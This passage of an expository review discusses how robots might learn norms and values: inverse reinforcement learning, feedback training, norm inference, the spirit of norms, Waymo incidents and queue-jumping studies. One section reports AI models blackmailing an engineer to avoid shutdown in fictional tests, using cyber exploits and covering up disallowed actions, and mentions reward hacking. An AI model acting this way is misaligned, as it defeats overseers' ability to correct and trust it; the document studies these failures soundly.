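The search is easier if R has a simple form. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, so the machine has to learn only the weights. In the hospital corridor, the features might be the length of the trip, whether the trolley had to stop and whether the visitor got an answer. Suppose the porters always pull in, wait and then answer. In the earlier toy example, driving on took 60 seconds, stopping in the middle took 80 and pulling in took 100, with a penalty of 1 point for every ten seconds. Pulling in then beats driving on only if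 an answer is worth more than 4 points, and beats stopping in the middle only if the penalty for halting the trolley is more than 2 points.

The robot can learn nothing else from these trips. The penalty for halting a trolley could be 3 points or 3,000. The difference would affect the robot's behaviour only in a new situation, such as a corridor where the nearest gap in the wall is so far away that pulling in takes a minute longer than stopping. The extra minute loses the robot 6 points, so it would block the trolley if it had settled on a penalty of 3 but not if it had settled on 3,000. Even a reward of zero for everything fits the porters' behaviour, since every action is then equally good. Any inverse reinforcement learning method therefore needs a further way to choose among the rewards that fit.

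Abbeel and Ng's algorithm produces a policy that performs nearly as well as the expert's under the expert's unknown reward function, even though it may never recover that function. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, a robot whose trips have the same feature totals as the porters' trips gets the same reward as the porters, whatever the weights are. But the guarantee assumes that the features are known. If the porters also care about whether the patient is frightened, and nobody listed that as a feature, the guarantee doesn't cover it.

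### Learning from feedback

Porters can demonstrate only their own behaviour, and people may want a robot to behave differently. Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses people's judgments instead of demonstrations. *Learning Machine Morality through Experience and Interaction* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2023) describes a process in which people rank the outputs of a partly trained model and developers use the rankings to train it further.

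For a delivery robot, staff might watch pairs of video clips and say which robot behaved better. A second program, the reward model, then learns to give each clip a score R that predicts these choices. The usual formula is

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B))).

Equal scores predict an even split, a difference of 1 predicts that 73% of the choices will favour A, and a difference of 2 predicts 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the choices people actually made are as probable as possible. Finally, reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest value of

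expected R − β × (distance from the original policy),

where β controls how far training may change the robot's initial behaviour. The second term is needed because the reward model is reliable only for behaviour similar to the clips people judged. Without it, the robot may well find some strange manoeuvre that scores highly and that nobody wants, a problem known as reward hacking.

According to Tennant and colleagues, the method's main strength is that it can teach values that are hard to define. Developers have made language models less toxic without specifying every possible toxic wording. A hospital could perhaps make a robot considerate in the same way. Besides reward hacking, Tennant and colleagues warn that learning needs a great deal of data and that someone may deliberately corrupt that data.

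The formula also discards information that a norm-following robot would keep. If 73% of choices favour the robot that pulls in, a quarter of the staff may firmly disagree, or everyone may find the clips hard to tell apart. These cases differ in prevalence and demand, but the formula gives them the same score. Adding 100 to every score would leave the predictions unchanged, so no score marks the point where behaviour becomes unacceptable.

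### Alignment with a reward function

When the value is a reward function, "value alignment" means that a machine's behaviour scores well on the reward that people act on or judge by. Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, credit Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark with proposing inverse reinforcement learning for this purpose. They point out that this kind of alignment concerns the machine's behaviour, which should agree with the values people would express. The machine need not contain those values in a form that anyone could read or change. Abbeel and Ng's learner, for example, may match the expert while using the wrong reward.

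Arnold and colleagues consider this inadequate for a machine that acts among people. Their argument has roughly four steps:

1. People judge an action by the agent's intentions and reasons, by the norms that apply, and by what the agent would have done if things had been different. Many norms also depend on what happened earlier.
2. A reward function inferred from behaviour states none of this, and it cannot even reproduce some norms that depend on history.
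3. A machine that cannot give an account of its actions in these terms cannot be held to account or properly corrected.
4. So a machine needs explicit norms, and inverse reinforcement learning by itself will not provide them.

### How well the argument holds up

People clearly judge one another in this way. Arnold and colleagues give the example of someone opening a fire hydrant. The person may want to put out a fire or cool children in a heat wave, and there may be a drought with restrictions on water use. The person turns the valve the same way in each case. Conversely, calling a nurse and holding a patient's hand are different behaviours that can satisfy the same norm of attending to someone in pain.

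It is less clear whether a robot needs all four elements, since the people around it often need only conformity. A reward function can also do more with counterfactuals than the argument implies. It assigns numbers to actions the robot did not take, so an engineer can change the input and find out what the robot would have done if the trolley had been empty. But the only explanation available from the calculation is that one action had a higher total.

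Arnold and colleagues prove the claim about history with a three-state example. Translated to the hospital, the state records only whether the robot is at the pharmacy, in the corridor or on the ward. After leaving the pharmacy, the robot must go through the corridor to the ward. After leaving the ward, it must go through the corridor but not back to the ward. The correct turn in the corridor therefore depends on where the robot came from. But for any reward function over these states and actions, some policy that always takes the same action in a given state earns at least as much as any other, so no reward function can single out the alternating behaviour. Arnold and colleagues say that a fixed turn will be wrong half the time, but a robot running continuously would do worse. If it always turned toward the ward, it would make one correct delivery and then shuttle between the ward and the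 corridor.

A reward is Markovian if it depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that such a reward can't express some tasks, whether the task is specified as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of trajectories. In each case, an algorithm can find a Markovian reward if one exists and detect when none does. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives conditions under which a Markovian reward can express tasks in three further classes. One class is modal tasks, which concern what an agent could do as well as what it does.

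An ordinary reward is enough if the state also records where the robot came from. But in *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*, Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018) argue that a designer who knew which facts about the past to record would practically know the norm already. They also reject recording the entire past, because the robot would never be in the same state twice and could not learn from repetition. They accept that a program could instead add the memory it needs while it learns, and say that their own method, norm inference, does this.

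The first of these answers is too strong. A designer can record where the robot came from, who last spoke to it and whether they said yes, without knowing what norms depend on those facts. The point about repetition applies to a learner that keeps a separate entry for every state, but neural networks generalise across inputs that never recur, and a reward model can score a whole conversation rather than a single step. Kasenberg and colleagues suggest that recurrent neural networks could store the relevant history, but object that people could not read what was stored. The argument from history is therefore sound against a reward defined over a sparse description of the present, but the only objection it leaves against learned rewards in general is that people could not read the stored history.

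Legibility is also a matter of degree. An engineer can get some information from a learned weight on a named feature such as "trolley had to stop", but can't tell from it whether the porters were following a norm or avoiding injury.

The step from legibility to accountability is the most debatable. A hospital can answer for its robot, and engineers can retrain it, even if nobody can read its reward function. Arnold and colleagues reply that correction has to work in the moment, before one mistake leads to others, as well as in a later review. This is a good point about a robot in a busy corridor. If a nurse says "not in front of the lift", a robot with stored norms can change the relevant entry, whereas the instruction gives a robot with a learned reward only one more data point to learn from.

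Arnold and colleagues illustrate the need for correction with a simulated shop. An agent can pay 30 dollars for a trinket worth 60 to it, or leave without paying and risk a penalty of 100. Ignoring a small charge for time, buying earns 30 and stealing earns 60 − 100p, where p is the chance of being caught. Stealing therefore earns more when p is below 0.3, and a machine that learns from such shoppers will learn to shoplift. They concede that learning from observation generally has this problem. Norm inference would have it too, unless the machine had evidence that other people disapprove.

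Their remedy is a hybrid in which norms written in logic restrict what the agent may do, and reinforcement learning finds the highest reward among the actions that remain. In their example, an agent on a three-by-three grid can reach either of two goals. If a norm forbids entering one goal, the agent learns to go to the other, even if the forbidden goal is nearer and worth more.

### Norm inference against inverse reinforcement learning

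The 2018 paper tests the two kinds of learning. Norm inference, like inverse reinforcement learning, starts from recorded behaviour, but it looks for a temporal logic statement that would explain that behaviour. A candidate scores well if it is short and if the demonstrator violates it far less than a random agent would. The second requirement excludes empty statements such as "always be somewhere in the building". The program measures violations much as Kasenberg and Scheutz's vacuum cleaner did, by counting the time steps it would have to suspend. It searches by genetic programming, which repeatedly varies and recombines formulas and keeps the better ones.

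Crossing two kinds of demonstrator with two kinds of learner gives four combinations, and Kasenberg and colleagues ran experiments on two of them.

| Learner | Demonstrator follows a norm | Demonstrator maximises a reward |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse reinforcement learning | Care task, 500 trials | Assumed to work |
| Norm inference | Not run here; earlier work gave encouraging results | Grid task, 50 trials |

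In the care task, a robot must give care if and only if the person's most recent signal was consent. At each time step, the person gives consent with probability 0.1, withdraws it with probability 0.1, and otherwise gives no signal. There are six possible states, defined by whether the robot gave care at the previous step and which signal, if any, is present now. In each trial, a planning program that was given the norm demonstrated it in 30 runs of 30 steps. The learner inferred a reward from these runs and then acted for 30 runs of its own. In every trial, it acted wrongly in 30% to 70% of the steps, either giving care without consent or withholding care that the person wanted.

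Kasenberg and colleagues attribute the failure to missing memory, since the state doesn't include the person's current wish. But the state does include the robot's last action, which gives the same information if the robot has obeyed so far. The robot could obey any new signal and otherwise repeat its last action. That policy depends only on the current state, and a reward of 1 point for every action that follows it would make it optimal.

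The more likely cause is the form of the reward. The learner could assign rewards only to the six states, not to the actions taken in them. In this task, the next state depends on the robot's action and on chance, not on the current state, so if only states earn rewards, an action that is best in one state is best in all of them. The learner could do little except always give care, never give it, or be indifferent, so an error rate around 50% is to be expected. The three-state example from 2017 is better evidence about memory, because the state there lacks information the robot needs. The care task would be good evidence about memory if the robot sometimes had to stop and recharge, because its last action would then no longer show whether it had consent.

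The grid task reversed the roles, with a demonstrator that pursued rewards and a learner that inferred norms. The demonstrator moved around 16 cells, each with a reward drawn at random from a normal distribution. It followed the best policy for those rewards in 30 runs of 30 steps, although one move in five went in a wrong direction. Norm inference then produced statements about which cells to be in and when, and another agent planned its behaviour to satisfy them. In many cases, this agent's average reward over 30 steps was close to the demonstrator's, but Kasenberg and colleagues plot the individual results without giving an overall average or a success rate.

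This is a respectable result, given that there were no norms to find. Kasenberg and colleagues compare it to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", in which an observer predicts a thing's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and aims, whether or not it does. The task may have suited the method, though. When rewards are attached to cells, the best policy is often to reach a valuable cell and stay nearby, which a short formula can express. A reward that balanced speed, courtesy and battery life would probably be much harder to express in a short formula.

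The experiments never gave both learners the same task, and all the demonstrators were programs. Kasenberg and colleagues say that norm inference could in principle find the norm in the care task but would take a long time, so they leave untested the combination of method and task that matters most for their case. Norm inference also needs someone to supply its vocabulary, including the concept of consent. They acknowledge this, and note that inverse reinforcement learning usually needs a list of features too.

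The method may also infer a formula that explains people's behaviour very well but describes only a widespread preference, such as putting milk in coffee, rather than a norm.

### What can be right, good or a reason in a learning system

Knoks and Slavkovik ask what moral words could describe in a reinforcement learning agent, regardless of how it got its reward. An action in a given state is locally good if its reward is positive, and right if it belongs to the optimal policy. In the toy example, pulling in to the wall is locally bad because it takes time, but it is still right. Policies can also be good, better, right or fitting. The reward itself can only be an amount of good or bad, or a reason, as explained earlier.

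Words like "right" and "optimal" are relative to a standard. If the reward measures only how fast the robot delivers, the optimal policy is right only as a means to fast delivery, just as sacrificing a queen can be right as a means to winning a chess game. Knoks and Slavkovik treat morality as a separate domain that can conflict with the agent's other goals, so they hold that it needs its own reward function.

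They also find it strange that a single reward lets an action be good in only one respect. In their example, smoking a cigarette gives immediate pleasure but harms your health, while going for a run is uncomfortable but healthy. A reward signal combines the pleasure and the harm into one number, and the agent can't recover them from it. Reasons also come in different kinds, such as promises and harms, and it isn't obvious that they can always be added up like numbers.

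A designer can partly answer this by having the robot keep the separate terms for time, the trolley and the visitor that are added together in the toy reward for the corridor. The robot could then report that pulling in was slower but spared the patient a delay. However, the terms would still trade off against each other, so a large enough time saving could always outweigh blocking the trolley.

Knoks and Slavkovik apply their analysis to three proposals. In the first, from 2016, David Abel, James MacGlashan and Michael Littman describe a machine that is uncertain whether the ethical act is to bake people a cake or to kill them. Baking earns 1 point in one possible state, and killing three people earns 3 in the other. The machine can also ask a companion which state it is in. If both states are equally likely and a wrong act earns nothing, the expected reward is 0.5 for baking at once, 1.5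 for killing at once and 2 for asking first, so the machine asks. Knoks and Slavkovik approve of the "true" ethical utility function because it gives moral words something to refer to. But the machine asks because asking has the highest expected reward, and its policy is moral only incidentally. The underlying moral theory is also very odd, since killing three people is the best act in one of the states.

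In the second proposal, Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues trained a program in 2019 to play the video game Pac-Man without eating ghosts, even though the game awards 200 points for eating a frightened one. Inverse reinforcement learning on demonstrations produced a cautious policy, ordinary reinforcement learning produced a high-scoring one, and a third component chose between them at each moment. The learned weight for eating ghosts was −0.97, which is easy to read as disapproval. But the learned function rewards eating dots too, because the demonstrators were playing the game as well as sparing the ghosts. Knoks and Slavkovik conclude that the function mixes morality with the aims of the game, and that there is no principled basis for calling the resulting behaviour moral.

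The same problem that arises with Pac-Man would arise in a hospital. Porters' hurry, politeness and wish to avoid the matron all affect how they walk down a corridor. A reward inferred from their trips combines these motives, and a robot that reproduces it cannot tell which of them a patient could fairly insist on.

Knoks and Slavkovik judge the third proposal, by Manel Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, the most promising. It gives the agent several reward functions, one for each value, and ranks the values strictly. The agent finds the policies that maximise the reward for the highest value, then chooses among them using the reward for the next value, and so on. One of the values, achievement, stands for the agent's own task and may never come first. With several rewards, an action can be good in one respect and bad in another, so the one-respect problem largely disappears.

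They object first that the ranking is the same in every situation, whereas the relative weight of moral considerations seems to vary. A child's life outweighs a promise to come to dinner, but some promises outweigh some benefits to a child. Strictly ranked rulebooks for cars have a similar problem. They also think achievement doesn't belong among the moral values. If it ranks above one of them, the agent will sometimes neglect that value to get its work done. A delivery robot that ranked punctuality above courtesy would ignore every visitor whose question would delay it by a second. Ranking achievement last removes this objection, though the robot might then rarely deliver anything on time.

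Such systems are difficult to compare in practice. Vishwanath and colleagues list 13 papers that use several objectives and 7 that use inverse reinforcement learning or a variant of it. They found that research teams rarely use the same test settings, and that most compare an ethical agent with one that has no ethics rather than with a rival design. Only resource-sharing tasks have become common. A game in which agents must put rubbish in a bin rather than throw it at each other appears in four papers, all by the same team.

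### Whether trained values carry over to new situations

Knoks and Slavkovik repeat the criticisms that an agent that learns from human feedback can give no justification beyond having maximised its reward, and that its moral behaviour does not carry over to new environments. The best recent evidence on the second criticism concerns language models, not robots.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, examined why earlier versions of Anthropic's language model Claude sometimes misbehaved in fictional tests, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers concluded that gaps in safety training were largely responsible. Almost all of the feedback training had consisted of ordinary chats, and what the model learned there did not reliably extend to situations where it could use tools and act on its own. The model also misbehaved considerably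 more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

Claude Sonnet 4 then received different kinds of extra training, and its rate of misbehaviour was averaged over three tests. The amounts of training are in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

| Extra training | Amount | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting temptations similar to the tests | 30 million | 15% |
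| Similar examples in which the AI also reasons about its ethics | about 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on examples of good behaviour alone had little effect, even though the examples closely resembled the tests. Training on advice worked with far less data, although in those conversations the user faces the dilemma and the AI only discusses it. It also improved results on a separate, broader audit, whereas Kutasov and colleagues found that training on near-copies of the tests did not. Much of the benefit came from a final step in which Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's account of how Claude should act and why. Without that step, the rate was 19%.

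In other experiments, the models were trained on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well. This cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

Trained values can therefore carry over, which counts against the general criticism. But the training that carried over best included many reasons and drew on values that a company had stated in writing. This fits Arnold and colleagues' remark that a machine trained only on behaviour might learn what to do but not why. The experiments don't establish that Claude acts on the reasons it gives. Kutasov and colleagues add that their tests cover a limited set of scenarios, and that these methods would not stop a model from learning to exploit a badly designed reward.

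Good results on such tests do not guarantee good behaviour in use. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude and other AI systems have used cyber exploits against real people and systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions. Lindsey's interpretability team at Anthropic studies what happens inside such models, partly to anticipate how training will shape their alignment.

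Lindsey also describes work relevant to accountability, in which the team examines a model's internal activity after it does something unwanted to find out what led to the decision. This is becoming more important because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Contrary to what Arnold and colleagues feared, investigators can thus recover part of an explanation from a system that has no stored norms. But the work requires specialists and often happens after the event, so it is little help to a nurse who wants the robot to move out of the way immediately.

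These percentages do not apply to a delivery robot, which learns from far less data and mostly acts without words, but the testing method does. A hospital that trained a robot in busy daytime corridors would learn little from testing it in another busy corridor, and much more from testing it at night or during an evacuation.

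## Exceptions and the purpose of a norm

An evacuation would be a hard test because it changes which norms make sense. Normally, the delivery robot does well to pull over to the wall and wait until the corridor clears. During a fire alarm, a robot that does this may block the fire door.

When an alarm goes off in a shop, people usually see at once that they need not keep their places in the queue, though few could have listed this exception beforehand. In *Understanding the spirit of a norm* (*AI Magazine*, 2023), Arnold and Scheutz call what people grasp in such cases the spirit of a norm, meaning the unstated purpose and limits from which a competent person can tell when and how the norm applies, even in new circumstances. On this view, shoppers who stay in the queue after the alarm are oblivious rather than compliant.

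Someone who misses the spirit of a norm often breaks no rule. Arnold and Scheutz describe a customer who takes twelve giant cases of bottles to a checkout for twelve items or fewer. The people behind roll their eyes, even though the customer is within the limit. Such cases are difficult for a robot that learns norms partly from disapproval, because an eye-roll is harder to detect than a reprimand and carries less information about the mistake.

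### Three problems at a red light

Arnold and Scheutz raise three problems that are easy to confuse, all of which can arise at a red light. If a police officer waves a driver through, the driver has to know whether obeying the officer takes priority over stopping at the light. If the light is broken and never turns green, the driver has to know where the norm stops applying. If the light works but there is no cross traffic and a car is about to crash into the driver from behind, the driver has to know what the norm is for. Staying put would serve neither of its purposes, which are to regulate traffic and prevent harm.

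The weights and rankings described earlier help a robot decide which of two norms to follow, but only once it knows that both apply. Location alone is not enough to determine this. Arnold and Scheutz imagine paramedics who carry a patient out of a library through an office and a bookshop. The library's norm of silence gives way, and people in the office and the bookshop should let the paramedics through, but an electrician making a critical repair in the utility room should carry on working. A robot that stores its norms by location has no entry that covers all these places at once. Defining the boundaries more precisely, such as a shop's threshold to the inch, would not necessarily help.

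A norm's purpose is even harder to write down. Arnold and Scheutz imagine an unattended plate of cookies with a sign saying "Take One". The host could obey the sign by letting each colleague take one, then carrying off the dish and keeping the rest without ever having taken more than one. A robot sent to fetch cookies for a whole ward could also obey it by coming back forty times and taking one each time.

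### A kerb in Pittsburgh

Arnold and Scheutz retell a 2019 news report about a delivery robot in Pittsburgh that stopped in the middle of a kerb cut, the ramp between pavement and road, to wait for the light. It blocked a wheelchair user who was trying to get across. They describe the spirit of the norms the robot was following as not interfering with a person whose only path runs through where you are standing.

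Each of the four strategies could have led to the same mistake. Suppose four robots wait in the same kerb cut while a wheelchair user crosses towards them with no other way off the road.

The first robot has explicit rules: wait at the kerb cut, do not enter the road on red, and do not touch pedestrians. It breaks none of them by staying where it is. The rules have no exception such as "unless someone needs the kerb cut to leave the road". This exception is easy to write after the event, but the designer would have had to think of it beforehand. A broader rule against blocking anyone's only path would cover more cases, but the robot would have to work out which paths a person can use.

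A utilitarian robot can fail because of its weights. Suppose, with invented numbers, that backing away makes it miss the green light and delays three customers by 60 seconds each, or 180 seconds in all, while staying delays the wheelchair user by 20 seconds. If every second counts equally, the robot stays. It moves only if a second stuck in the road counts more than nine times as much as a second waiting for lunch. Any sensible designer would set the weight higher than nine, but only after realising that someone could get stuck there. The autonomy test that Kim and colleagues propose does better, because blocking the ramp is inconsistent with the person's plan to leave the road. But the robot still needs the information that the ramp is the only way out.

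A robot might learn its values from recordings of busy pavements, where pedestrians stepped around it. Being blocked made them take an extra step at most, so the robot would learn a small penalty for blocking someone. That penalty suits every situation in the recordings but is far too small for this one.

The norm-following robot has learned that people wait for the light and insist that others do too. It may never have seen anyone insist that a kerb cut be kept clear, because pedestrians generally move before anyone has to ask. It has good estimates of how common waiting is and how strongly people demand it, but no information about what waiting at the kerb achieves, so it cannot tell that its own waiting has made the crossing more dangerous.

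These failures can also occur in other combinations. A norm-following robot can have the wrong weights, and a robot with explicit rules has no information about their purpose. One more rule, number, recording or norm would correct each robot's behaviour at this particular kerb, but nobody knows before the event which one to add.

### Waymo on the freeway

Driverless cars have similar trouble at higher speeds. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo robotaxis drove into an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, a Waymo on Interstate 280 came up behind traffic that highway patrol officers were holding back so that debris could be cleared. *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* (Potter, 2026) reports that the car edged towards an opening near the patrol cars and hesitated. The officers closed the gap, and the car moved back into the stopped lane.

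On 11 November, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that the department saw a pattern of "recurrent incursions" into construction zones that earlier corrections had not fixed. Waymo replied that the Route 101 incident caused no injuries or collisions and that the episodes were largely isolated. It also says its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. If that figure is right, a car can be safer than human drivers overall and still enter construction zones that nearly every driver knows to avoid.

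Waymo had already recalled 3,871 cars in June for entering construction zones, including seven that drove between cones in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May. TechSpot's *Waymo recalls 3,871 Robotaxis after cars drove into active construction zones* (2026) quotes two possible causes from the recall filing. One was "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", which is a mistake about which norm takes priority. The other was failing to recognise the construction zone, which is a mistake about where a norm applies. An earlier fault was a mistake about when a norm stops applying. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) records that some Waymos stopped for a school bus and then drove on before it had switched off its flashing lights or pulled in its stop arm.

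The incident with the patrol cars looks more like a failure to understand purpose. The gap was physically open, and a driver has a reason to stay out of it only if they understand that the officers want everyone to stay behind them. But the car may have misclassified the patrol cars as slow traffic, in which case a better understanding of what traffic breaks are for would not have helped.

### When people accept queue-jumping

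People deal with many exceptions easily, and psychologists have used queues to study how. For *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022) recruited 407 people online and kept the answers of the 301 who passed an attention check. Each person imagined a queue at a deli, a bathroom or an airport security check, and read about people who wanted to go to the front. For each of the 25 cases, participants answered yes or no to whether jumping the queue was acceptable.

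The researchers also noted whether the person wanted the main service that the queue was for, and whether they had already waited. Five of the deli cases show how these can vary:

| Who wants to go to the front | Wants the main service? | Has already waited? |
|---|---|---|
| A customer who dropped his soup spoon | No | Yes |
| A customer eating lunch who wants another soda | Yes | Yes |
| A diabetic who urgently needs sugar | Yes | No |
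| A customer who wants a sandwich | Yes | No |
| A customer with questions about next week's catering order | No | No |

If people had applied the rule "no cutting in line", they would have rejected nearly every case. If they had applied it with an exception for anyone who didn't want the main service, their answers would have fallen into two clear groups. Instead, the share of people who said yes varied by degrees from case to case. The amended rule treats the diabetic and the customer who wants a sandwich the same, and it lets the catering customer hold up the queue.

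Participants also estimated how much better or worse off the queue-jumper and the people in line would be, on a scale from −50 to +50. One question was what would happen if everyone in the same situation jumped the queue. The answers correlated with the verdicts more strongly than any other rating. Participants were less likely to accept queue-jumping if they thought things would go badly when everyone did the same. This resembles Kim and colleagues' generalisation test, except that these participants were estimating harm.

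The correlation does not prove that people reached their verdicts this way, because the same people gave both answers and may have chosen ratings to fit a verdict they had already reached. Half gave ratings first and half gave verdicts first, and the order made no detectable difference in any of the 25 cases. Awad and colleagues suspect that people had already weighed the consequences before being asked about them. But the result fits rationalisation equally well, and with roughly 50 people per order in each setting, the study could easily have missed a small effect.

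A related study of 403 people comes closer to testing purpose directly. As *When to Make Exceptions* (2022) describes it, the researchers added a classroom and varied how long the person would delay the queue, how badly off they would be if they had to wait, and whether they were violating the function of the queue. Someone who has already waited and received a rotten apple isn't trying to avoid the wait, so exchanging it does not defeat the point of queueing. This gives a robot something more definite to check than "the spirit of queueing". (The same paper used these cases to test language models, which a later section discusses.)

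Levine (2024) explains such judgments by proposing that people imagine a negotiation, or "virtual bargain", and use its result to decide whether they may break the rule. In a simple example from Awad and colleagues, you may take some coffee grounds from a colleague's desk, despite the rule against taking other people's things, if you know that the colleague would agree, perhaps because they will want some of yours another day. At the kerb in Pittsburgh, the customers would presumably agree to wait another minute for their food so that the wheelchair user could get off the road, while the wheelchair user would hardly agree to stay there to prevent that delay.

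All these experiments concern what people find acceptable, which may differ from what is right. The queue-jumpers were human, and people might let a diabetic go first but still object when a robot goes first to buy sugar for one.

### A model of when to override the rule

Awad and colleagues turned their findings into a model with three layers. The first describes the scenario: the place, the reason for jumping the queue, and whether the person wants the main service. The second contains evaluations of factors such as the delay to others, the benefit to the queue-jumper, and what would happen if everyone did the same. The third is the verdict. A direct link from the scenario to the verdict represents quick rule-following. The model represents slower thinking about whether to override the rule as a route through the evaluations.

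Suppose someone at the back of the bathroom queue is about to vomit. Under the direct link, they may not go first because they haven't waited. The evaluations support an exception, since the delay is short, the alternative is unpleasant for everybody, and little would go wrong if everyone in that condition went first.

In a longer version of the study, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2024) found that the model predicted participants' answers better than standard machine-learning methods, including XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, and support vector machines, which look for a boundary between the two kinds of answer. This is good evidence that the extra structure helps when a learner has little data. It is weaker evidence about robots, because people supplied the estimates of harm and benefit used to build the model, and a robot in a deli would have to make such estimates itself.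 The researchers expect the approach to work for many other social rules, but they tested only this one.

### Whether rules or data could capture a purpose

*Norm Deviation in Multiagent Systems* (2023) describes a tension designers face between making agents respect norms and having them deviate when blindly following a norm would make things worse. Arnold and Scheutz claim that neither rules nor data alone can teach a robot when to deviate. Awad and colleagues largely agree, arguing that rules fail when they are too general for an unusual case, and that learning from examples fails when the exception is very different from anything in the training set.

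The case against rules is fairly strong. Awad and colleagues give the example of a sign reading "no vehicles in the park". Taken literally, it might keep out ambulances and wheelchairs but let in drones, which can be just as dangerous and disruptive. A designer can add an exception for ambulances, but recognising that drones should also stay out requires knowing that the rule is meant to keep the park safe and peaceful.

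Someone could write that purpose into the rule book. "Do nothing that disturbs the safety or peace of the park" is a good instruction for a park keeper, but it isn't an explicit rule in the sense used here, because a program can't check its condition without first judging what disturbs the peace. The claim therefore holds for rules that pair a checkable condition with an action, but not for every instruction a person might write.

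Arnold and Scheutz's argument against learning from data starts from the problem, described earlier, that behaviour does not reveal its reasons. They imagine a distracted pedestrian about to step in front of a truck. They argue that a robot that has never seen someone pushed to safety in this situation will not push the pedestrian, because the reward it has inferred will typically not include preventing harm to others.

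This example proves less than they suggest, because the result depends on what the learner has seen. A robot that had watched people catch a falling child, pull a friend back from the kerb and drag a swimmer out of the water might well have learned that preventing serious injury outweighs the norm against rough handling, even if it had never seen a truck.

Arnold and Scheutz also doubt that human feedback would solve the problem. They ask how many comparisons a robot would need to learn the spirit of "wait for your turn" or "show her some respect", and suggest 100, 1,000 or more. They add that people may struggle to compare two equally bad actions, and may disagree so much that no clear preference emerges. These are real difficulties, but not knowing how many comparisons a robot would need doesn't show that the number is impossibly large.

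One objection to their claim is that enough varied data might teach a purpose indirectly. A learner that sees people queue in a thousand situations and stop queueing in a hundred others has some evidence about how the two sets of situations differ. Children must do something similar. Arnold and Scheutz cite research by Bregant, Wellbery and Shaw, which found that children seem to focus more on the spirit of a rule as they get older. Arnold and Scheutz attribute this to cognitive development, but growing experience and the many explanations that adults give children could also account for it.

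The evidence so far is mixed. In the experiments with Claude described in the previous section, examples of good behaviour helped much more when they included ethical reasoning. This supports Arnold and Scheutz's view that reasons are hard to learn from behaviour. But the reasoning was itself training data, so the experiments also count against the view that data cannot convey reasons. The Waymo incidents are harder to interpret. Months after a recall aimed at construction zones, the company's cars still entered one. But closures are rare and differ widely, so the cars may have needed more varied data or simply better detection.

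The argument against learning from data is therefore convincing for a robot that learns only from what people do or which of two clips they prefer, but much less so for a system that also learns from what people write about why they do things. None of these experiments tested whether such a system could also recognise a blocked kerb in time.

### Giving the robot a purpose to consult

Arnold and Scheutz propose a hybrid in which the robot learns four things: what kind of context it is in, which explicit norms apply there, which consistent set of those norms to follow, and which of the remaining actions best achieves its goal. Their example is a request for directions, much like the lost visitor's. People ask for directions at hotel desks, in car parks and over the phone, and the robot has to learn that these situations share little except that one person wants to know the way and another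 may be able to tell them.

The basic norm is to give directions if you know them. It has many exceptions, such as when a stranger asks the way to your partner's workplace, when you are in a theatre where you may not speak, or when a robber wants help escaping from a shopping centre. Arnold and Scheutz suggest adding a condition that the context is "normal". This shortens the norm, but the robot still has to work out which contexts are normal, which was the original problem. They admit that researchers know how to solve only the last of the four learning problems, choosing the best permitted action, and have made some progress on learning explicit norms.

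None of the four steps has the robot learn what a norm is for. Arnold and Scheutz presumably expect the purpose to emerge from the exceptions and priorities it learns. A designer could instead store a purpose with each norm, such as "make way for trolleys, so that patients are not delayed or distressed". The robot would then have a reason to drive past an empty trolley waiting for repair and to make way for two nurses carrying a patient in a chair.

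A stored purpose also gives people a way to persuade the robot to break a norm. Arnold and Scheutz cite the sociologists Gresham Sykes and David Matza, who in 1957 described five ways people justify breaking norms, such as insisting that nobody gets hurt. A visitor in a hurry could tell the robot that the patient on the trolley is asleep and won't mind waiting. Arnold and Scheutz want robots to make clear how far they can reason about norms, and to leave the rest to people. In their example, a shop's robot can't reason about the medical protocols that a doctor treating a customer on the shop floor may have to consider.

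A hospital could apply this by letting the robot act on a norm's purpose without asking when that makes it more careful than the norm requires, and making it ask staff first when that would make it less careful. The robot could then back away from the kerb cut and move clear of the fire door without asking. But a car built on the same principle would stay at the red light even if the driver behind was about to hit it.

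## Whether prevailing norms are good norms

A robot that asks staff before it relaxes a norm relies on the staff's judgment, but sometimes the staff's own norms are bad. For example, a ward may have firm norms about which patients' complaints of pain to take seriously, and a robot could learn them perfectly, including any that are unfair.

Tom Coggins and Steffen Steinert, in *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* (2023), argue that researchers have paid too little attention to this problem. Their argument has roughly four steps:

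1. A norm is something that members of a group expect of each other, and their expecting it does not make it good.
2. A robot that learns norms from a community, by watching or by asking, acquires the norms that prevail there.
3. Some prevailing norms harm people, and others persist although many of those who follow them privately dislike them.
4. So a robot can comply with its community's norms and still behave badly, or in ways that the community doesn't want.

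The first step fits all three definitions of a norm discussed earlier, none of which mentions goodness. The second needs qualifying, since a designer can filter what the robot learns. The third is hard to deny. The conclusion is the fairly modest claim that compliance is not enough for good conduct. It is compatible with Malle and colleagues' view that robots must follow the norms of the communities they join, as long as this is not all they need.

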